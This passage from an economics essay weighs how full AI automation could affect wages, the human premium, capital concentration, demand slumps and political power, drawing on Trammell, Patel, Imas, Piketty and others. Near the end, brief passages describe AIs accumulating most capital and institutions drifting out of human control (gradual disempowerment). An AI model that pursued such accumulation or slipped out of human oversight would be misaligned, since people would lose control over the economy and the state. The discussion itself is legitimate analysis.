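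Land, beaches, old paintings and patented products will stay scarce too, and rich buyers can bid for them. They can also spend without limit on contests such as lawsuits, advertising and war, where all that matters is who spends more. People who want status can get it by owning a rocket company or a football club rather than by hiring staff. And those who never feel they have enough capital will save more than everyone else, so their tastes will count for more as their wealth grows.

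Even if the human premium survives, a few stars might collect most of it. A recording or broadcast lets one singer reach everyone, so the labour share could stay well above zero while typical wages fell towards zero as a fraction of GDP. Care is different, because a nurse can sit with only a few patients at a time. If the premium is for company and attention, it will spread across far more people than if it is for performance.

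Imas replies that the history of craftsmen is misleading. Weavers lost their customers to factories when most households were poor and cared more about a cheap shirt than about knowing the weaver. Once ordinary goods cost almost nothing, people could shift their spending back to human work. As evidence, he points to today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answered in the comments that rich people have bought more human services than poor people since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have risen hundreds of times since then, yet people still spend almost nothing on performers. Today's rich show how people spend extra money when the range of products is fixed, but AI will also invent new products.

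Trammell and Imas both cite Joachim Hubmer (2023), who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Yet labour's share of national income fell as the country grew richer, because firms kept finding new uses for capital, which supports Trammell's view of the long run. In the debate on Patel's podcast, Imas accepted that labour's share goes to zero if new machine goods appear fast enough and the human sector has no similar source of variety. He was more confident that spending will shift towards human services in rich countries over the next few decades, which could be true even if Trammell is right about the long run.

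### Work that the law reserves

Governments can reserve jobs for people however good machines become, as they do with judges. Constitutions do the same for elected office by requiring candidates to be citizens above a minimum age. But these rules protect few jobs. The United States has roughly 30,000 judges and about half a million elected officials, most of them part-time, who together make up well under 1 percent of the workforce.

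About a fifth of American workers hold a licence, but licensing often protects the job of approving work more than the job of doing it. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to draft a contract, or half an hour to read and sign one that a machine has drafted. One lawyer can then take responsibility for ten times as many contracts. Unless clients want ten times as many, fewer lawyers are needed, even though the law still requires one for each contract. Where careful checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, licensing saves most of the jobs.

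Imas thinks clients also pay lawyers so that somebody stands behind the advice and can be fired. *Human-Provenance Verification* similarly emphasizes that in such work, whether AI can match the output matters less than whether it can bear legal and moral liability. The argument is weaker for legal liability, because the company that runs a driverless taxi can pay for a crash, and an AI company or its insurer could pay for a bad contract. But a machine can't be ashamed or go to prison, and many people want decisions such as criminal sentences made by someone who can.

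Trammell told Patel that requirements for human judges, jurors and licensed professionals are all "transitional". People have changed their political systems many times, and he expects AI-run systems to outcompete the others if they work much better. That may be right over centuries, but it is little help in predicting how long a particular rule will last. Juries have survived for about 800 years for reasons other than efficiency.

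Public opinion is probably a better guide to the next few decades. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation of about 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI, and 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than people. Resistance in the occupations that made up the difference was therefore mostly about performance and would fade as AI improved. Resistance did not fade for a small group that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, respondents found replacing these workers morally repugnant however good the machine was. But survey respondents don't have to pay for their preferences. A parent who objects to robot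 childcare may feel differently when a human carer costs ten times as much, and the cost disease makes that gap grow every year.

### A therapist, a chess player and a priest

Therapy is what Restrepo calls supplementary work, not a bottleneck. It is much less clear whether people would pay extra for a human therapist. Restrepo imagines software that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and doubts that anyone would insist on a person instead. The survey suggests that many would. Some of the people who turn to software for comfort had no therapist, so its popularity doesn't show that they prefer it to a person. Licensing laws can reserve the title of therapist and give patients somebody to hold responsible, but they can't stop people from confiding in a chatbot.

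Therapists also can't serve a million clients at once, so the most popular ones would not take all the income. But even if every adult saw a human therapist for an hour a week and each therapist had 25 clients, therapy would employ only one adult in 25.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers now play far better than any person, yet people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch bots. This is the clearest case of a human premium, and tournament rules protect it by banning players from consulting computers. But only a small number of players make a good living from prizes, because a fan who can watch Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's best player, has little reason to pay to watch the player ranked five-hundredth. Most people who earn a living from chess teach it, and they face competition from software.

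A Catholic priest has the strongest protection of the three. A machine can write a sermon, but under church law only an ordained man can say Mass or hear confession, so even a much better machine could not replace him. Like a judge, the priest holds an office, but his authority comes from the church rather than the state. The survey respondents, most of whom are not Catholic, also put clergy among the jobs that machines should never have. The job may still be poorly paid, and demand for it can fall. In much of Western Europe, church attendance dropped sharply long before machines could write sermons, as people chose to spend Sunday mornings in other ways.

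## Who would own an automated economy

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, as Trammell expects, a family's income will depend almost entirely on what it owns. Trammell and Patel worked out the consequences for inequality in their essay of December 2025. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rich families save more of their income than others and earn higher returns, so capital tends to concentrate in fewer hands.
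2. So far this has not made incomes ever more unequal. Capital needs workers, so accumulating it lowers returns and raises wages.
3. Full automation ends that need, and returns stay high however much capital people accumulate.
4. Fortunes then grow apart without limit, unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes intervene.

The first step comes from Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, whose account of the past Trammell and Patel reject.

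### Piketty's argument

Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, compares the return on capital, r, with the economy's growth rate, g. In his example, the return is 5 percent and growth is 1 percent, so a family can reinvest a fifth of its capital income, spend the rest, and still see its fortune grow as fast as the economy. If it reinvests more, its fortune grows faster than the economy.

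Wealth inequality starts with luck and behaviour. Some parents have one child and others have five, some investments fail, and some heirs spend everything. A wider gap between r and g makes the resulting differences in wealth larger and longer-lasting, but the gap doesn't create inequality by itself, since families with equal fortunes and equal habits would stay equal. In Piketty's simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points is enough to raise the richest 1 percent's share of wealth from 20–30 percent, about the level in Europe and the United States when he wrote, to 50–60 percent, as in Europe before the First World War.

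In his 2015 account, Piketty expects inequality to settle at a finite level, though possibly a very high one, because families keep having good and bad luck. He also expects institutions and political shocks to play a major role this century, and doesn't treat the gap between r and g as the main tool for forecasting it. Trammell and Patel describe him as saying that inequality tends to grow indefinitely until some shock resets it, but the prediction of unlimited growth is mostly their own. That prediction requires that shocks stop breaking up fortunes, which they think could happen if AI makes the world more stable or gives people more control over what their descendants do with the money.

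### Why capital has not taken everything already

Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes very unequal only if the asset earns a large part of all income. Two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, for example, and this hardly affects inequality. The effect of concentrated capital ownership therefore depends on whether capital's share of income rises as people accumulate more capital, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

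Most estimates are below that. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined the 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that Trammell and Patel cite, and put the long-run US elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. At elasticities in that range, a tenfold increase in capital per worker would cut the capital share from a third to between 3 and 26 percent.

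The true figure may be lower still. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. But researchers can estimate the elasticity in many ways, and they tend to publish results that are positive and statistically significant. When data are noisy, only large estimates are significant, so the published average is too high. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies with better methods reduced it further to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the likely range.

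Depreciation makes the case for Piketty's view of the past weaker again. Owners can spend or reinvest only what remains after they replace worn-out machines, so inequality depends on income after depreciation. In that calculation, substitution is harder:

elasticity after depreciation = elasticity before depreciation × (capital share after depreciation ÷ capital share before it)

If owners receive 35 percent of output and depreciation takes 15 percent, their share of what remains is 20 out of 85, or 23.5 percent. An ordinary elasticity of 1.25 then becomes 0.84 after depreciation, and the ordinary elasticity would have to be about 1.5 to reach the threshold of 1. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the fall and rise in the net capital share*, argued on these grounds that Piketty's account needs much easier substitution of capital for labor than economists had assumed. AI raises the required elasticity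 further, because AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, while older kinds of equipment typically lose 5 to 10 percent. If owners received 50 percent of output and depreciation took 30 percent, the ordinary elasticity would have to reach 1.75, which machines that could do every job would still easily exceed.

Rognlie also examined seven large rich economies and found that the only long-term rise in capital's share after depreciation came from housing. Elsewhere in the economy, the share fell from 1948 through the 1970s and then recovered. The value of capital relative to income peaked around 1980, when capital's share was near a low. If accumulation had been driving up the share, the two should have peaked together. Piketty favors property prices and changes in bargaining power as explanations for the recent rise, and says only that robots may matter in the future.

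All these estimates describe economies in which people still did much of the work, so they are good evidence about the past and tell us little about machines that could replace anyone. Automation could also increase wealth inequality well before it is complete. In the model of *Uneven Growth* (2022), families accumulate wealth until a random event wipes it out, and the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by this amount:

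return gap = p × s × capital share after depreciation

Here p is the yearly chance of losing the fortune, and s measures how strongly people prefer steady spending. With an illustrative p of 4 percent and s of 2, raising the capital share from 30 to 45 percent widens the gap from 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points. In Piketty's simulations, a smaller change doubled the wealth share of the richest 1 percent.

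### What Americans own now

Wealth in the US is already much more unequal than income, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 compared with 0.42, and shares in companies are more concentrated still. Trammell and Patel give the distribution for 2023, and the last column is derived from their figures.

| US households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares | Average holding, relative to all households |
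|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times the average |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

The typical holding in the top group is about 2,700 times that in the bottom half. The Gini coefficient would be 0.9 even if everyone within each group held the same amount, and the true value is probably well above that. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no shares.

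The kind of wealth people own matters because automation will not make every asset more productive. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a house does not help build or run robots. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So most of a house's value lies in the building, which slowly wears out, or in its closeness to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less once people stop commuting to jobs. Shares should do better than houses, and young private companies designed around AI should do better still, but few households own stakes in such companies.

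The forecast for housing is the least certain part of this. Rognlie's results attribute capital's long-term gains so far to housing, which is also the asset ordinary families are most likely to own. People may keep paying to live near friends, family or a good beach even when they no longer need to live near work. If housing keeps its value, the income Gini coefficient would be closer to 0.75, the current figure for wealth, than to the 0.95 that Trammell and Patel suggest is possible after full automation. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

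### How fortunes would pull apart

Suppose two families start with equal fortunes in a fully automated economy where capital returns 20 percent a year after depreciation. One saves 90 percent of its income and the other saves 50 percent, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 percent a year.

| Years | Fortune of the family saving 90% | Fortune of the family saving 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
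| 10 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 25 | 63 | 11 | 6 |
| 50 | 3,927 | 117 | 33 |

The thrifty family at first spends a fifth as much as the other family. After 23 years it spends more, and after 50 years it spends nearly seven times as much. At a return of 5 percent, the same habits would make it only 2.6 times as wealthy after 50 years, so most of the wealth gap comes from high returns. Wages would make the gap smaller today, because a family that spends its investment income can still live on its pay and start saving again.

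Today, returns would fall if all rich families saved as much as the thrifty family. When robots can use the new equipment, returns stay at 20 percent, so the family can keep saving this much indefinitely.

Some people expect inequality to freeze instead. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument that once AI runs every business, nobody can get rich by founding one, and everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so the order of rich and poor on the day of full automation would last forever. Trammell and Patel accept that this would happen if returns, saving and taxes were equal and there were no shocks. They doubt that people will all save equally, and the table shows how much unequal saving matters.

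They also doubt that returns will be equal, because large investors can buy assets that small ones can't. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast, and until these firms go public, only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge, and that publishing the details would help competitors. Small savers can't afford to investigate such a firm the way a large investor can, so they offer less for its shares.

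Founders currently limit this concentration because their new fortunes displace old ones. When AI systems found companies instead, the profits go to whoever owns the AI. Firms would also have less reason to sell shares to the public if the public had little money to invest. On the other hand, AI could make private firms easier to value, or let millions of small savers pool their money cheaply. In the two-family example, a difference in returns matters less than a difference in saving. If both families saved 90 percent but one earned 18 percent instead of 20, its fortune would be a little under half the other's after 50 years.

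Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning capital. Imagine an investment that each year either triples or becomes worthless, with equal probability. Someone who stakes everything every year has one chance in 1,024 of owning anything after ten years. Someone who stakes half their fortune doubles it in a good year and halves it in a bad one, so they typically end up about where they started. Staking a quarter gives the fastest typical growth, about 6 percent a year. This is the fraction given by the Kelly rule, a formula that gamblers and investors use. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually.

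### Inheritance

Most people today save from their wages and spend the savings in retirement. Young workers start with little and catch up with their parents. Without wages, they could catch up only through gifts and bequests. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, and the child's knowledge or talent would make no difference.

A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to limit how fast their heirs can spend, for example with trusts that pay out slowly. They also expect charitable foundations to own a growing share of the economy. American foundations must spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but if capital returned 20 percent, a foundation that spent the minimum would still grow by about 15 percent a year.

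Parents who live much longer would keep their money longer. Mowshowitz expects AI to cure ageing, in which case people would leave few bequests and the first generation of owners would keep their capital. Either way, someone born without capital would have no ordinary way to acquire it.

### Poor countries

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Many workers in poor countries produce little because they lack equipment and know-how, so importing both raises output quickly. Trammell and Patel, following Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect this catch-up to slow or end once robots can do the work anywhere. A country with a tenth of the United States' capital per person would still have about a tenth of its income per person, even if both countries saved the same share of their income.

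Foreign investors could still build automated factories in poor countries. When a foreign firm opens a garment factory today, much of the benefit reaches local people as wages, but an automated factory would bring them little beyond land rent and tax revenue.

Countries with useful natural resources would do better. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only around 5 percent of the world's income, so the poorest countries would receive only about that share even if they owned all of them. In practice, foreigners own a large part of these resources, about half in South Africa's case.

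This argument is about relative incomes. If capital returned 20 percent a year and a poor country reinvested half of that, its total income would grow 117-fold in 50 years, just like the less thrifty family's fortune. But that growth would go to the owners of the capital, and there would be fewer of them in a poor country than in a rich one.

### Whether returns would stay high

Fortunes can grow without limit only if returns stay high, and Albrecht doubts they will. AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, so an investor has to recover that loss plus about 3 percent as a reward for waiting. To give the 20 percent return after depreciation in the example, chips would have to earn half their price every year, forever. If they ever earned less than 33 percent, the capital share would settle at perhaps 70 or 80 percent.

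Such a limit would leave people with wages, but incomes could still be extremely unequal. If one person owned all the capital and everyone else earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient would roughly equal the capital share, 0.7 to 0.8. Ownership could also keep concentrating after growth stopped, because a 4 percent return is enough to keep a very patient family saving, while an impatient one would spend its capital. Albrecht's objection therefore weakens the claim that labour's share goes to zero more than the claim that ownership concentrates.

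Albrecht uses the same reasoning against Trammell and Patel's remedy, a steep tax on capital. If savers stop investing when the tax pushes their return below what they require, there will be fewer machines and lower wages, so workers pay for the tax. This assumes that savers supply capital very readily at a fixed return. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant (2026), in *Inelastic Capital*, find that when people want to save more, the price of existing capital rises as well as the quantity, so supply is less responsive than Albrecht assumes. Owners would then bear part of the tax. The same finding suggests that a rush to buy capital before full automation would enrich existing owners, while latecomers would get fewer machines for their money.

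### Whether owners would keep their property

Mowshowitz accepts that fortunes would diverge if all of Trammell and Patel's premises held, and calls this basic maths. He doubts the unstated premise that human property claims would survive. Governments have confiscated property throughout history, often from wealthy groups with little power.

The AIs might also become the owners. Mowshowitz expects them to get the best returns if the law lets them own property. If it doesn't, they would find it hard to trade or run businesses. The two-family arithmetic also applies to AIs. Without breaking any law, an AI that spent nothing on itself would increase its fortune by 20 percent a year. After 50 years it would have 2.3 times as much as the family that saves 90 percent, and 77 times as much as the one that saves half.

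In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives another reason to expect this. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know which ones to buy before people did. He thinks the human share of all capital would probably fall to roughly zero, and the descendants of today's rich would inherit little. That may be too confident, since the outcome depends on how much freedom people give AIs to act for themselves. But it is a serious objection to the idea that owning shares would protect people. Shareholders depend on courts, governments and the company's own AI systems to keep honouring their claims, and the rewards for ignoring those claims would be larger than ever.

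### Abundance and competition

The technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether ownership would matter. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if robots can do every job, they can do every job for everyone, so nobody would need to own one to have food, clothing and any service they want. He suspects that Trammell and Patel are really worried about envy, since people judge their lives by comparison with others, and social media has made this worse by showing everyone how the rich live. But if envy lasts, he says, people will also keep wanting things made by other humans, which would give people work.

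Mowshowitz also isn't troubled by inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing while someone else owned a galaxy, as long as the owner couldn't turn that wealth into power over him. But Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone could spend $10 million a year.

Thompson's argument doesn't cover people who have neither wages nor capital. Robots might be able to make food for everyone, but these people couldn't pay for it, so they would get it only if someone else paid or the robots' owners gave it away. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up fund Y Combinator, answered Trammell and Patel that open markets would serve people better than redistribution because competition lowers prices and raises quality. Lower prices help people who have some money. If prices fell by 99 percent, $1,000 in savings would buy what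 $100,000 buys now, but a person with no money could still buy nothing, which is why Mowshowitz calls relying on markets alone "literally suicidal".

Competition would still determine who gets rich. Developers of past technologies kept only a small part of the gains. For example, most of the growth that railways made possible went to the people who bought and sold goods carried by rail. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that the AI industry is highly innovative despite having few firms, and that breaking up its market power could raise prices in the long run by weakening the incentive to innovate. If AI firms compete hard, they can't keep charging far more than their costs. But those costs include the normal return on chips, buildings and robots, so in a fully automated economy the owners of capital as a group would still receive nearly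 all the income.

Where competition is weak, automation also creates rents, meaning income beyond what it costs to supply the machines. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that differ in wealth and skill and can't fully insure themselves against losing their earnings. The effect on them depends partly on how much of the rents reaches domestic owners of assets. A household that loses pay can still gain if it owns enough capital. Suppose automation cuts wages by $100 billion, creates rents of $120 billion and leaves prices unchanged. If all the rents go to domestic shareholders in proportion to their current holdings, the country gains $20 billion, but the poorest half of American households receive only $1.2 billion of the rents. If half of the rents go abroad, the country loses $40 billion.

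Few households could buy enough capital to replace their wages. Replacing a salary of $50,000 takes $1 million at a 5 percent return, or $250,000 at 20 percent. Someone who saved $5,000 a year at a 5 percent return would need about 26 years to reach even the smaller sum, and would have to keep earning a wage throughout.

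## What production would be for, and who would hold power

If the owners of capital received all income, it isn't obvious who would buy what the machines made. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that a mass-market economy must decline once machines take most jobs, because its workers and its customers are the same people. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, applied the idea to AI in a widely read scenario from February 2026. In the scenario, companies lay off office workers, the workers spend less, and firms with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake". Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP" (Fortune, 2026), meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, since machines buy nothing for themselves.

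### Who buys the output

An economy that pays no wages can still sell everything it produces. Suppose it produces 100 in a year, all of which is income for the owners. They spend 20 on food, houses and travel, and 80 on new machines, power plants and data centres. If it takes 300 of capital to produce 100, and a tenth of that capital wears out each year, then 30 of the new equipment replaces old equipment and 50 adds to the stock. The next year the economy can produce about 117.

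Demand fails only if owners hold back from investing as well as from consuming. Suppose firms want only 30 worth of new machines, while owners still consume a fifth of their income. If firms produced 100, owners would consume 20 and 50 would go unsold. Firms would then cut production, which would lower owners' income and consumption. The decline would stop when owners' savings had shrunk to 30, the amount firms invest.

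| What happens to the owners' savings | Owners consume | New machines | Other households buy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms invest all of them | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Firms want only 30 of new machines | 7.5 | 30 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Firms want 30, and the government borrows 50 and gives it to households | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Falling interest rates normally prevent the slump in the middle row. When owners want to save more than firms want to borrow, loans get cheaper and more investments become worthwhile. But central banks can't push rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Demand falls short when money ends up with people who neither spend it nor lend it to someone who will, so an owner who buys a safe bond doesn't cause a slump if the borrower spends the money.

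In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas calculates how far output could fall in an example where workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people buy little more because they already have most of what they want. If investment is left out, output falls from 100 to about 52. With investment included, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of it, compared with 15 percent before. Firms in the example invest far less than that, and output falls to about 37.

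Imas considers such a high rate of investment unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more common. China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for about two decades, so the rate is high but not absurd. Machines that can do any job would also create many profitable projects. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel called it crazy to imagine that nobody would want to build more data centres to run them. Imas agrees that the conditions for a collapse are improbable, and says he wrote the essay to show this.

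Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes the investment firm Citadel's conditions for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand: firms would have to adopt it much faster, it would have to replace nearly all labour, governments would have to do nothing, investment would have to absorb very little of the savings, and compute would have to grow without constraint. The last two conditions are hard to reconcile, because growing compute that fast would require enormous investment in chips and buildings.

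Too little saving could also shrink the economy. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people's savings from their wages pay for the next generation's capital. When software starts to last longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below where it started, with 65 percent less capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. The demand collapse depends on owners saving too much, so the same owners' saving can't cause both problems.

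### Slumps along the way

A slump is more likely during the transition, while many people still live on wages. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn. Their pay always returns to firms as sales, so the level of output depends on the owners:

output = owners' spending ÷ owners' share of income

Suppose owners spend 40 on consumption and machines and receive 40 percent of income, so output is 100. If AI raises their share to 43 percent and the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners in the model still spend 40. Output then falls to 93, and workers' income falls from 60 to 53. With full employment, the same automation would eventually have raised output by 10 percent.

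A central bank that aims for full employment can turn the slump into a boom, but Fornaro and Wolf expect two difficulties. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and employers rarely cut pay, so prices have to rise instead. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment requires an interest rate below zero. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting a slump.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms might foresee the damage and still cause it. Suppose seven firms compete, and each can replace a worker who earns $100 with AI that costs $80. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. The firm that made the layoff saves $20 and bears only a seventh of the lost sales, $5, so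 it comes out $15 ahead. When all seven firms do the same, each loses $35 in sales for every $20 it saves, but a firm that held back alone would be $15 worse off.

The trap is much weaker when AI is cheap. If it costs $30, each layoff saves $70 and costs the industry $35, so owners as a group gain from some automation, although firms still automate more than would maximise their joint profits. The example also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Spending half of the $70 there would replace all the lost sales. With the $80 AI, spending the whole saving would replace only $20 of the $35. The worst case therefore arises only when AI is barely cheaper than the people it replaces. In the debate with Patel, Trammell called a long period like that possible but a narrow window.

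Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a single-industry model understates the harm, because people who lose their jobs also buy less from other industries. But the model counts owners' spending in other industries as lost. It leaves out both effects, so it can't show which is larger.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study a city whose law offices and design studios buy AI from a supplier elsewhere. To illustrate their result with invented numbers, suppose a full team costs a firm $30,000 more in wages than an automated office, but lets it keep 15 cents more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. The team pays for itself if sales exceed $200,000. If workers spend two thirds of their pay locally, each firm's sales might be $210,000 when every firm keeps its team and $190,000 when every firm automates. Each firm will therefore do what it expects the others to do. Every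 firm earns more if they all keep their teams, but once they have all automated, no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone.

That problem exists because money leaves the city. The AI supplier can still spend or invest its fees elsewhere, so demand could fall short for years in places that buy their AI from outside while the world economy grows quickly. How long any slump lasts also depends on how governments react. Imas thinks they would respond fast to a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points, as they did during the Covid pandemic. He worries more about a slow decline like that of American telephone operators, who lost their jobs over about 20 years and mostly ended up in worse-paid work.

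### Production without consumers

If demand holds up, the economy keeps growing while people buy a shrinking share of what it makes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how machines could extract materials, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and make the chips that run them. These machines would produce more machines, and growth would speed up until natural resources ran short. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes technological self-replication from financial self-sustenance, since even if machines can copy themselves, somebody still has to pay for the copies.

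Suppose output grows by 20 percent a year from 100, while people raise their consumption by 5 percent a year from 20. After 20 years, consumption has grown 2.7 times to about 53, but output has reached about 3,830, so people consume only 1.4 percent of what the economy makes. Nearly all the rest goes into making more machines. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that GDP would be a poor guide to progress in such an economy, because output can grow without making anyone's life better.

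Economists usually justify investment by the consumption it allows later. If the owners of capital keep postponing that consumption, it is fair to ask what the production is for.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, argues that production is for more production. In essays such as *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Teleoplexy* (2014), he treats capitalism as a process that uses people to build itself. People make tools, then tools for making tools, and each step puts more machinery between their work and the things they want. Eventually the means become the end, and human wants matter only because they started the process. Competition rewards whatever makes capital grow, and intelligence does this best, so in Land's view capital was heading towards artificial intelligence all along, and automation frees it from its dependence on people. "Nothing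 human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in *Meltdown* (1994). Marx had expected workers to take over the automatic factory, but Land doesn't think anyone will, and he doesn't regret that.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customers want to drive their children to football. Then algorithms and robots replace the staff, including the chief executive, because this is more profitable. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders. The company now sells its batteries to trucks that carry materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on opening mines and building factories with no people in it. *The AI Risk Spectrum*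 (2025) describes a similar scenario, the "Production Web", in which automated companies end up trading only with each other. Governments compete to host them because they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

Land's and Alexander's accounts both depend on who decides to reinvest the profits, and at present people do. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta and would rather have it build data centres than pay out its profits. Patel calls this an "almost Nick Landian preference", but it is one man's preference and he could change it. A company with no human owner is legally possible. The brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk are controlled by foundations, which have charters and boards but no owners. If lawmakers allowed AI systems to sit on such a board, and the charter told them only to make the company grow, the result would be Alexander's battery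 maker.

Land's argument also depends on competition eliminating owners who would rather consume than reinvest. Competition doesn't do this directly, because a firm fails when its costs exceed its prices, and owners consume out of what remains after costs. Someone who earned 20 percent a year on a factory and spent all of it could keep the factory indefinitely. Such owners lose only their share of total capital as others save, so savers' preferences count for more over time. If savers want more capital, the economy will look as if capital were directing it, although the cause is only that some people saved more than others.

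Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. He says rich industrialists have mostly wanted admiration, and in the end they bought things and founded libraries. Trammell replies that some people have always been exceptions, though until now their fortunes have eventually been spent. Spenders would be in danger if savers could outbid them for something in fixed supply, such as land, or if savers used their wealth to build armies.

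*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes a rule to prevent production for its own sake. AI systems would run the economy to provide what people want, as shown by what they buy. Goods that machines make for other machines would count only to the extent that they help provide it. The rule would prohibit Alexander's closed loop, but it would also give no weight to the wants of anyone with no money to spend, and somebody would need enough power to enforce it.

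### States that no longer need workers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that if AI did the work, the people in power would lose their reason to care about everyone else. Governments and companies now invest in people because an educated and healthy population produces more and pays more tax. In 2024, more than four fifths of US federal revenue came from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If revenue came from AI instead, money spent on schools would bring the state little in return.

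Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Rulers who can live on oil money don't need productive citizens. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries per person in Africa after finding oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, and Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in 1979, still ruled decades later.

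But oil states differ widely. Norway had been governing itself through parliament for generations when companies found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund now worth around $2 trillion. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and very little say in government. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes bad government. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. The evidence suggests that institutions matter a great deal, especially those in place before the money arrives.

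The comparison may still be too optimistic, because even oil states need people to staff the ministries and the police. Those people can refuse orders, whereas robots would refuse only if someone had designed them to. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers can strike, officials can stall, and a film that nobody watches loses money. As AI replaces people in each of these roles, institutions can drift away from what people want, even if no AI rebels and no dictator plans it. The changes reinforce each other. Automated companies can use their profits to influence laws, governments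 that rely on those companies for revenue have reason to protect them, and AI-made media can change what voters want.

### Whether people would keep a say

Trammell and Patel accept that workers' economic power helped spread democracy. But they think trying to keep human work necessary forever is hopeless, because building machines that replace people would become more and more profitable. They argue that people can keep political power even if their work is no longer needed, and that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier.

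High taxes on wages now discourage some people from working, so redistribution reduces total output. If machines did the work, this effect would disappear, though heavy taxes on capital could still slow growth and drive investment abroad. Taxes on capital might also be more popular, since voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. And redistribution would need only a small share of output. The American economy produces about $90,000 per person a year. If automation raised this tenfold, 5 percent of it would be $45,000 per person.

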